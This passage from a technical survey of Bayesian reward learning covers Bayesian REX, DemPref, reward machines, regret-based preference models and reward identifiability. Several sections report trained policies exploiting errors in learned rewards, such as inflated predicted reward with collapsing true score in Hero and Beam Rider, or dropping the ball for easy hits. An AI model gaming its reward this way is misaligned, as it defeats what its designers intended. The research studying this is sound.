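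Ranking 12 demonstrations gives 66 labeled pairs. With these labels, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a powerful graphics processor to produce one sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) had reported the same gap for an earlier version.

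The gap is real, but these figures overstate it. Successive MCMC samples are nearly identical, so Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth sample, which leaves fewer than 10,000. The five minutes also exclude pretraining, which did use a graphics processor. The ten hours are for training a new policy from scratch for every proposal. The comparison predates methods that infer Q-values directly, such as the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and QVIRL.

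### Grids small enough for both methods

Planning on small grids is fast enough to run both methods and compare how much they learn from the same amount of data. Brown and colleagues used 100 random grids of 36 squares, with four features and trajectories of 20 steps. The table shows the average policy loss, which is the best possible policy's return minus the learned policy's return. No policy could collect a return of more than 10.

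| Data | Method | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Ranked random trajectories | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Ranked random trajectories | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

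With more than five optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL was clearly better. Optimal demonstrations come without a ranking, so Brown and colleagues generated random trajectories and labelled every demonstration as better than all of them. The resulting policy was close to the best one, but the loss stopped falling at 0.034, presumably because comparisons with random trajectories give little information about the difference between a good trajectory and the best one. Bayesian IRL compares each of the expert's actions with everything else the expert could have done, including actions that were almost as good.

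With ranked random trajectories, Bayesian REX was always better, and with 20 or more it did as well as Bayesian IRL with optimal demonstrations. This is the more striking result, since producing a random trajectory takes no skill at the task. But two random trajectories give only one comparison, which is not enough to learn four weights.

The third row is a harsh test of Bayesian IRL, because the method received no ranking and β was 50, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake. It therefore looked for reward functions that would make wandering at random the best policy. A lower β would have given these bad examples less weight. In a fairer test, Brown and colleagues used a form of Bayesian IRL that can learn from both good and bad demonstrations. They gave it 20 ranked trajectories, labelling those at the top of the ranking as good and those at the bottom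 as bad. Its lowest loss was 0.843, when they labelled the top and bottom tenths. Bayesian REX achieved 0.006 with the full ranking, so most of its advantage remained.

The table compares the methods using equal numbers of trajectories, but not equal human effort. Thirty trajectories form 435 pairs, and even an efficient sorting method needs about 108 pairwise judgements to rank them. The rankings also contained no errors because they came from the true reward function. The experiment therefore shows which method learns more from ideal data of each kind. With real people, which method learns more also depends on how hard it is for them to demonstrate the task and how often they misjudge a pair.

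### Playing Atari from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games, using the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX. GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, can't use rankings, so it received ten demonstrations about as good as the best of the 12. The table shows average scores over 30 games for policies trained on the posterior's mean reward and on its most probable reward.

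| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 370 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, and GAIL never matched it. This is good evidence that rankings can make poor demonstrations useful, but weaker evidence against learning from demonstrations in general. The T-REX paper cites a 2018 study in which the leading IRL methods failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. GAIL was therefore an easy baseline to beat, and later methods such as IQ-Learn have played Atari games well from demonstrations alone.

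Using the posterior didn't clearly produce better policies than using a single reward estimate. The mean reward led to higher scores than T-REX in three games and lower scores in two. In Enduro, its score was more than three times that of the most probable reward, perhaps because averaging over many samples removes some of the quirks of a single reward function. In two other games, though, the most probable reward did slightly better.

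The rankings came from the true game scores, not from people. T-REX still worked in most games when online workers made mistakes in their rankings, but that doesn't show that Bayesian REX's posterior would still have the right width. The Bayesian REX likelihood also assumes that all the comparisons come from one reward function. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), which studies groups of people who want different things, uses Bayesian REX as a baseline because it generates a large set of candidate reward functions.

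### The policy that does nothing

A posterior also lets us estimate how good a policy is, and how uncertain that estimate is, without knowing the true reward. Brown and colleagues played 100 games with a policy and averaged the feature totals. Multiplying this average by each sampled w gives a distribution of predicted returns. They looked at its mean and its 5th percentile, a cautious lower bound.

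They tested this on four partly trained policies for each game and on a policy that does nothing. The table shows the best of the partly trained policies and the most revealing of the others.

| Game | Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
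| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the player alive until the simulator stops after about 100,000 steps. Better demonstrations tend to last longer, so many of the sampled reward functions give a small reward for every step survived. These rewards add up to a higher mean return than any partly trained policy gets. But the value of those steps varies between samples, so the lower bound on the return is very low.

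The prior may contribute to the problem. It excludes any reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative return, which favours positive rewards for staying alive.

In Seaquest, the lower bound failed as well. No demonstration had shown a player surviving without scoring, so nearly all the posterior samples rewarded survival, and the bound could not reveal a mistake they shared. Adding a single ranked example of a player doing nothing lowered that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2, well below the bounds for the other policies.

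In Breakout, the bound was too pessimistic about the best policy because this policy broke far more bricks than any demonstration had, and the sampled reward functions scored it differently. Adding one ranked example from this policy and one from the policy that does nothing corrected the estimates for both. A low bound therefore means that a policy is either bad or unlike the demonstrations, and somebody has to look at its behaviour to find out which.

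Simpler measures of uncertainty had different weaknesses. An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave the policy that does nothing a lower bound than all four partly trained policies in all five games, whereas Bayesian REX did so in three. But in Breakout, the ensemble's bounds ranked the partly trained policies in the reverse of the correct order. Another method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, failed to flag the policy that does nothing in three games.

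Even with fast inference, a policy must still be trained on the inferred reward. Brown and colleagues used 50 million frames of play and a graphics processor to train each Atari policy. This training happens once, after the inference, instead of once per sample. The trained policy can also exploit errors in the reward. In a test on 2,000-step stretches of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the inferred reward had a predicted return of 68.1 and a true score of 649. A policy trained on the true score had a predicted return of 36.7 but scored 2,135. People must also supply the labels, and extra labels corrected the estimates in Breakout and Seaquest.

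### One demonstration, then questions

The grid results suggest using both kinds of data. A few good demonstrations provide a lot of information quickly, and comparisons can correct what the demonstrations get wrong. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, do this with a method called DemPref. It first turns the demonstrations into a distribution over weights,

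P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β Σ w · Φ),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and w has a length of at most 1. It then uses this distribution as the prior for a series of comparisons, choosing each pair to be as informative as possible.

The formula requires no planning because it leaves out the normalising sum, even though that sum depends on w. In the delivery example, a demonstration of route A has feature totals of (1, 0), so the formula gives exp(βw₁), which doesn't depend on w₂. The robot therefore learns nothing about flowers from seeing the owner avoid them. If the designer had counted intact flowerbeds instead of trampled ones, the totals would be (1, 1), and the same demonstration would be evidence that the owner likes intact flowerbeds. The full likelihood, σ(w₁) · σ(−w₂), leads to the same conclusion under either description. DemPref's first stage therefore gives only a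 rough estimate of w, which the comparisons have to correct.

Even as a rough guide, demonstrations reduced the number of comparisons needed in simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. Palan and colleagues measured accuracy by how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones in direction. After one demonstration and ten comparisons, DemPref was as accurate as comparisons alone were after 30 in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. Three demonstrations were better than one in driving and landing but worse in reaching, where good demonstrations were harder to produce. Poor demonstrations can concentrate the prior on the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

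A variant of DemPref keeps the demonstration as one of the options in each question and replaces it with any option the person prefers. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. With a poor demonstration in the driving task, ten of these questions worked better than 25 ordinary ones.

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm with seven joints to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with Bayesian IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People thought the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question.

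The two amounts of data had produced similar accuracy with a simulated person, so the difference probably comes from how real people supplied the data. Many of them struggled to steer the arm. The robot trained with IRL often didn't reach for the goal, because its reward function put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer in one of the test set-ups than in training. If the IRL system also left out the normalising sum, this may have made the problem worse. The study didn't test comparisons alone, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

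### When to switch and when to stop

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık and colleagues extended DemPref by choosing questions for their expected information gain, the criterion that also makes questions easier for people to answer. They argue that a robot should collect all its demonstrations before asking any questions. The total information about the weights is

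I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers | demonstrations),

where I is the expected reduction in uncertainty. The robot can't influence what the person demonstrates, so the demonstrations are worth the same whenever they arrive. But the robot can choose better questions if it has already seen them. A delivery robot that has watched its owner deliver a parcel can spend its questions on the flowerbed.

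The argument is convincing for a single question. For a series, the proof assumes that picking the best question at each step also gives the best series, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere is not guaranteed. The proof also doesn't apply if the robot can choose where the expert starts, since later demonstrations could then be better targeted than early ones. In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, starting with the demonstration was consistently better than adding it after the questions, but the difference was small, much smaller than the benefit of having a demonstration at all.

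The stopping rule ends the questions once none is worth its cost. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because a question becomes less informative on average as the robot learns from other answers. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where total information gained minus total cost was highest.

Bıyık and colleagues give no corresponding rule for how many demonstrations to collect, though they found that one reliably helped and that several imprecise ones could do harm. Their studies with people also did not test demonstrations and information gain together. The study comparing DemPref with IRL used the older criterion for choosing questions, and the studies of information gain used no demonstrations. They tested the order of the data and the stopping rule only on simulated people.

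### Demonstrations that guide exploration

DemPref relies on a few features chosen by hand. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks to learn from both kinds of data on nine games. The policy starts by imitating an expert game tester, and the demonstrations stay in its training data throughout. A separate network learns the reward from comparisons of clips lasting 1.7 seconds. In the basic version, the demonstrations affect only the policy. A second version also uses them to train the reward network, by automatically labeling clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the policy's early play.

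Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the true game score. It gave between 1,133 and 6,800 answers per game, and Ibarz and colleagues ran each set-up three times. Using both kinds of data beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, though in only six games at every number of answers. Compared with using comparisons alone, the effect of adding demonstrations varied:

- In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone led to no progress.
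- In Q\*bert, about 1,100 answers with demonstrations were worth more than 6,800 without.
- In Enduro, demonstrations made the results worse, because the policy could already play much better than the expert.

The first result shows a limit of comparisons unrelated to the likelihood. If the policy never reaches anything worthwhile, people have only bad clips to compare. A demonstration shows where the reward is, and a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was often enough to improve performance significantly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, whereas the expert's demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge last 20 minutes.

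Ibarz and colleagues also ran each game with real contractors, though only once per set-up. The results were similar to those from simulated answers in most games, better in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, but errors at that rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. The worse results were due more to the contractors rewarding what looked like progress. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished dying, which does not lower the game's score, and the policy became passive.

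The reward function also became less reliable once people stopped providing comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward network and trained a new policy on it, the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. If people continue to provide comparisons, they can mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appears. This fits the Bayesian REX results in Seaquest, where one well-chosen label corrected an error that the lower bound had failed to reveal.

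### Newer combinations

More recent methods learn the reward function itself from both kinds of data. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which treats all the data as partial rankings of behaviour, so it can learn from comparisons, demonstrations of different quality, and demonstrations of what not to do. With limited data, LEOPARD outperformed earlier methods by a significant margin, and using several kinds of feedback was often better than using one. This supports the main finding of DemPref and of Ibarz and colleagues with a different method, although it does not repeat their experiments with people.

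*MAVRL* offers one explanation of why combinations help. In a small grid world, demonstrations left little uncertainty about the reward along the expert's path but a lot elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes led to high inferred rewards for squares that trajectories often passed through on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but provided little information about the squares around it. When all three were combined with a fourth kind of feedback, in which a person stops the robot, the inferred reward closely matched the true one.

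## What form the reward and value functions must take

The designer of a reward inference method rules out some answers before seeing any data by assuming a form for one or more of the reward function (such as a weighted sum of features), the value function (such as a network that outputs Q-values), and the posterior (such as a normal distribution). These assumptions are largely separate, though easy to confuse. Bayesian REX restricts the reward to a weighted sum of 64 features, needs no value function to compute its likelihood, and lets the posterior take any shape. QVIRL restricts the Q-values and the posterior, and its rewards follow from the Q-values through the Bellman equation.

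### Linear rewards and Gaussian processes

A weighted sum of features is easy to fit, but only works if the designer finds features on which the reward depends linearly. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf in which it controls only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle can be higher for hard shots than soft ones, or for left than right, but its maximum is always at the edge of the range, so no weights make a medium-speed shot towards the middle the best. The distances to the targets would be better features, but the designer would have to know where the targets are.

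A Gaussian process treats the reward as an unknown function instead of a list of weights. It assumes that the rewards at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, and that points with similar features have similar rewards. A common formula for the covariance between the rewards at x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where v is the overall variance and λᵢ says how quickly the reward can change along feature i. If λᵢ is 0, the feature is irrelevant. With a single feature and λ = 1, two points have a correlation of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

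*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) combined this prior with the maximum-entropy likelihood of demonstrations. The method also learns each λᵢ, so it can identify which features matter. Levine and colleagues tested it on grids of 1,024 squares scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the method found rewards that worked as well as the true ones, while maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward did not. Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect the two methods to perform about equally when the designer already has good features.

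In the driving simulation, the driver went as fast as possible except near police vehicles, so the penalty depended on the combination of speed and nearby police. On the training highways, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods when the features were discrete, but on new highways it did much better. A reward function with the wrong form can therefore reproduce behaviour in one environment and fail to do so in another.

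The extra flexibility takes more computation. The method inverts a matrix at every update, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of reference points, so ten times as many points take a thousand times as long. Levine and colleagues keep this manageable by using only some of the states as reference points, but they still have to plan at every update. Learning the λs can also create several peaks in the likelihood, so they restart the search from random starting values.

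Bıyık and colleagues used comparisons, so they could avoid planning by defining the Gaussian process on features of the whole trajectory. Ten people gave eight mini-golf targets different scores, then answered 15 questions for each method. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for a linear reward, though these figures are rough because each person answered only five test questions. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear reward. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process could match the linear model. Bıyık and colleagues warn that many features make the computation heavy.

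### Neural networks and program code

A Gaussian process can learn a reward function from few examples because it assumes that similar points have similar rewards, but that assumption can be wrong. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) shows this with a grid called Binaryworld. Every square is red or blue, and a square's reward depends on the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares are blue, negative if five are, and zero otherwise. Repainting one square can therefore turn the best block into the worst, even though the other eight keep their colors. A linear reward function also fails, because under it, repainting a given square blue changes the reward by the same amount regardless of the other squares' colors.

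A neural network with two hidden layers learned the pattern accurately, whereas the Gaussian process gave inaccurate rewards to blocks it had not encountered. On the grids with coloured objects, though, the network needed more demonstrations to do as well as the Gaussian process. These tasks were small and artificial, but they show the trade-off. A network can represent abrupt changes, but it needs more data because it assumes less about similar states.

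Training the network on demonstrations still requires planning with soft value iteration at every update, because the gradient has the same form as for a linear reward, with the derivative of the network's output in place of the features. Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained larger networks directly on the map, without features describing each square's surroundings. These networks needed still more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

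*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) represents the reward as a Python program because neural networks are hard to inspect. A language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and some random ones, then writes an initial set of programs that each take a state and return a number. The search scores each program with the AIRL classifier formula, which favours programs that give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The language model then rewrites promising programs after seeing states that they scored badly, and the search keeps the best versions. In some tasks, a policy also trains on the best program's rewards, and the policy's trajectories become new negative examples.

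A program can in principle compute any computable function of the state, but GRACE can only find the functions that its language model generates. The table gives success rates on some simulated maze tasks, where GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
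| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

This large gain doesn't come only from using code, because GRACE's programs received an exact symbolic description of the maze, while the GAIL classifier received pictures of it. The matching-door result also shows a weakness in the search criterion. Sapora and colleagues report that their programs separated the expert's states from the others perfectly on every maze task, yet the policy for this task succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. A reward can identify success without giving a policy enough guidance to reach it. Asking the language model to add rewards for partial progress helped on some tasks, including opening two doors.

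On simulated robots, GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per task. Its best average return on the humanoid was 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models reason poorly about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. They consider neural networks better suited to such inputs and to raw images. The main advantage of a program is that people can read it and notice, for example, that it rewards standing near a door instead of opening it.

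### Why demonstrations bring in values

An expert opens a gate because of what lies behind it, so explaining the action requires an estimate of what follows. In the maximum-entropy model that Levine and colleagues use, the log-likelihood of a demonstration is Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)]. Both terms depend on rewards that the expert could have collected later, including on paths not taken. When a person rates a whole trajectory, the learner needs only a score for what happened. It can minimise

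Σ (yᵢ − G(τᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is the rating of trajectory τᵢ and G is any model that scores trajectories. G can be a linear function, a Gaussian process, a network or a program, and fitting it requires neither a value function nor planning.

Demonstrations allow the same freedom when there are only a few possible trajectories. In the delivery example, the robot computed the likelihood of route A from the scores of four routes, without any Q-values. Value functions become useful when there are too many routes to list, because soft value iteration can compute the normalising sum step by step. This method depends on the additive-return assumption that a trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

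Most methods for comparisons and ratings make this assumption too, although their likelihoods don't require it. The assumption lets the learner apply judgements of short clips to longer trajectories, and it provides a reward at each step for reinforcement learning. Training the policy still usually involves a value function, because most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state. The mini-golf robot is an exception because it makes only one shot, described by two numbers, and can search directly for the shot with the highest score.

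### Exactly one visit to the kitchen

Suppose a robot waits in the hall and has two chances to visit the kitchen and come back. Its owner wants exactly one visit and doesn't mind which chance the robot uses. Let x be the reward for a visit and y the reward for staying in the hall. The total reward is 2y for no visits, x + y for one visit, and 2x for two. The total for one visit is halfway between the other two, so one visit can't be better than both alternatives.

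Making the reward nonlinear doesn't get the robot to visit just once. A neural network whose only input is the current state gives the second visit the same reward as the first, because the robot is in the same hall and takes the same action. Discounting doesn't help either. If a visit is worth more than staying, the robot should go twice, and if it is worth less, the robot shouldn't go at all.

All three kinds of data lead an additive model to the same wrong conclusion. Set y to 0, so that x is how much the owner values a visit:

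- The owner rates one visit 1, and both no visits and two visits 0. The best least-squares fit to the four possible trajectories has a constant of ½ and x = 0.
- The owner prefers one visit to none and one visit to two. The likelihood is σ(x) · σ(−x), which is highest at x = 0.
- The owner demonstrates one visit per trip. Maximum entropy IRL matches the average count by setting 2σ(x) = 1, so x = 0 again.

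The robot concludes that the owner doesn't care about the kitchen. If it chooses at random whether to visit on each occasion, it makes exactly one visit half the time, and no policy based only on the current room can do better. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites an earlier study in which IRL without memory also did poorly when the true reward depended on history, and the resulting behaviour often earned no reward.

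Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian process could represent the owner's wish if the number of visits were one of the trajectory's features, since the reward could then peak at one visit. GRACE could represent it only if the state recorded earlier visits, because its programs take only the current state as input.

A more general solution is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the number of visits so far, a reward of 1 for the first visit and −1 for the second gives every trajectory the right total. However, the learning algorithm then has to learn which information about the past to include in the state.

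Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn the memory from ratings. Their model is

G(τ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), with hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ),

where h is the memory and δ is a rule for updating it. They learn r and δ together with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The loss is still the squared error in the predicted ratings, so fitting it needs no planning. In one task, treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key. The policy has to see h as well as the state, because otherwise it wouldn't know whether it had the key. Early and colleagues report that policies trained this way matched or exceeded those with access to the true rewards and hidden information. However, a program supplied the ratings, and the researchers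 limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two would be enough.

Topper and colleagues learn the reward's memory from demonstrations. They represent the reward as a reward machine, a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. For each candidate machine, they add its memory to the state, compute Q-values for the enlarged task, and compute the likelihood of the expert's actions. They search for the most probable machine by simulated annealing, which accepts many bad changes at first and fewer later.

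In one of Topper and colleagues' grid worlds, the expert had to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. After 100 demonstration episodes, the learner averaged a reward of 0.68, while the deliberately noisy expert averaged 0.55. In a version with weak and strong coffee, the learner scored 2.0 and the expert 1.37. The search examined 1,000 machines in the first task and 10,000 in the second, and Topper and colleagues kept the best of three runs. They also had to supply the number of memory states and the possible reward values.

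*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of defining a task and proves that each includes tasks that cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also gives efficient procedures for finding such a reward when one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which such a reward can express tasks in three further classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the agent should avoid risk.

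### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Even when the true reward is additive, people may not judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so a model that sums rewards ranks it higher, but most people would probably prefer the second.

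Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. The regret of a clip is the total amount by which its actions fell short of the best ones:

regret(τ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],
P(1 ≻ 2) = σ(regret(2) − regret(1)),

where V* and Q* are optimal values. Consider a grid where every step costs 1 until the robot reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a return of −2, so the additive model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

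Regret also differs from return when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but it is still a bad decision if tickets cost more than they pay on average. When transitions are certain and both trajectories run from the same start to the end of the task, the two models give identical predictions. The comparisons of whole delivery routes would therefore have the same meaning under either model.

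Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who judged short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model predicted people's answers modestly better, with an average test loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the additive model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, though the difference in returns was not significant with about 18. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs to help the additive model, which performed worse than a random policy without them.

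This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip. But it comes from one small task without randomness, and the researchers had taught the participants the rewards in dollars. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they know little about the task.

The main drawback is that the likelihood depends on optimal values, so each new candidate reward requires planning again. Knox and colleagues approximate these values with successor features, the expected feature totals from each state under a particular policy. They compute them once for a set of policies. Multiplying them by a candidate reward's weights gives each policy's value, and a softened maximum over the policies approximates the optimal value. The approximation is too low if the set contains no good policy for those weights, and this version works only for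 rewards that are linear in the features.

The posterior can also have several peaks when comparisons are modeled with regret. In the two-door example, suppose one clip shows the person entering the first door and another shows her entering the second, and both end before she picks a fruit. Both clips have a return of 0, so under the additive model, a preference for the first clip gives no information about the reward. Under the regret model, the likelihood of that preference is σ(|w|), the same as for the demonstration. The posterior again has one peak for liking red fruit and another for liking green.

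*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they compare summed rewards. The function that fits their answers is then the optimal advantage, Q* − V*. In the grid example, it gives 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away, instead of −1 to both. Choosing the action with the highest advantage works well on that grid without any planning. If something then blocks the shortest path, the learned function still penalises the first steps of the necessary detour, whereas the true reward of −1 per step remains correct.

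Learning a policy directly avoids the repeated planning. Under maximum causal entropy, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its advantage, so a learner can replace the values in the regret formula with log-probabilities. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes this approach, called contrastive preference learning, but notes that the additive model is still appealing because it simplifies reward learning and much research builds on it.

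### The form of the posterior

A sampler such as ValueWalk doesn't fix the shape of the posterior in advance. With enough samples, it can represent skew or several peaks, although it may stay near one peak for a long time. AVRIL and QVIRL use variational inference with normal distributions, which have one peak and no skew. A mixture of two normal distributions could represent the two peaks in the two-door example, but the designer would have to choose the number of components.

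This choice doesn't depend on the kind of data. Bıyık and colleagues learn from comparisons and also fit a normal distribution, using the Laplace approximation. Levine and colleagues use a Gaussian process as a prior but keep only the most probable rewards, so using a Gaussian process doesn't mean that a method reports its uncertainty. The table shows how several methods combine the assumptions.

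| Method | Data | Form of the reward | Values in the likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Demonstrations | Gaussian process on state features | Soft values, from planning | Single estimate |
| ValueWalk | Demonstrations | Implied by Q-values | Table or network of Q-values | Samples |
| QVIRL | Demonstrations | Implied by Q-values | Network of uncertain Q-values | Normal distribution |
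| Bıyık and colleagues | Comparisons | Gaussian process on trajectory features | None | Normal distribution |
| Bayesian REX | Comparisons | Linear in learned features | None | Samples |
| Knox and colleagues | Comparisons | Linear in given features | Approximate optimal values | Single estimate |
| Early and colleagues | Ratings | Network with memory | None | Single estimate |

Some forms of reward make a posterior hard to use even when samples are available. Topper and colleagues look for a single reward machine because it isn't clear what the average of several would be. A robot could run the machines side by side and average their rewards, but ten machines with three memory states each could have 59,049 combined states.

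A flexible posterior can't make up for a reward of the wrong form. Suppose the robot in the hall uses an additive reward, with a standard normal prior on the reward x for each kitchen visit. The owner says 100 times that one visit is better than none and 100 times that one is better than two. The posterior for x is then centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, whether the robot approximates it with samples or a normal distribution. The robot is nearly certain that the owner hardly cares about kitchen visits, even though the owner consistently preferred one visit to none or two.

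## What the data leave undetermined, and how much data is needed

The robot in the hall went wrong because no additive reward could express what its owner wanted. Even with the right form, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. If two reward functions give every possible observation the same likelihood, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the prior ratio, however much data is collected. For example, watching the person enter the first door repeatedly could never separate the two peaks for red and green fruit.

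### Four rewards for one plan

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three ways in which an optimal expert's behaviour leaves the reward open. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change what is best, and the same behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that differ in other ways. An important case of the third is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and changes the reward to

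r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, each discounted γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step. On an endless trajectory, only −Φ of the starting state remains, so every trajectory from the same start gains or loses the same amount.

The yard and door example from the section on computing the posterior illustrates this, again with γ = 0.9. The table compares the true reward with three others, including one shaped with Φ = 10 at the door and 0 in the yard. The last two columns are for a Boltzmann expert with β = 1.

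| Reward function | Stay at door | Move to door | Stay in yard | Move to yard | Chance of moving to the door | Chance of staying there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubled | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Shaped | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

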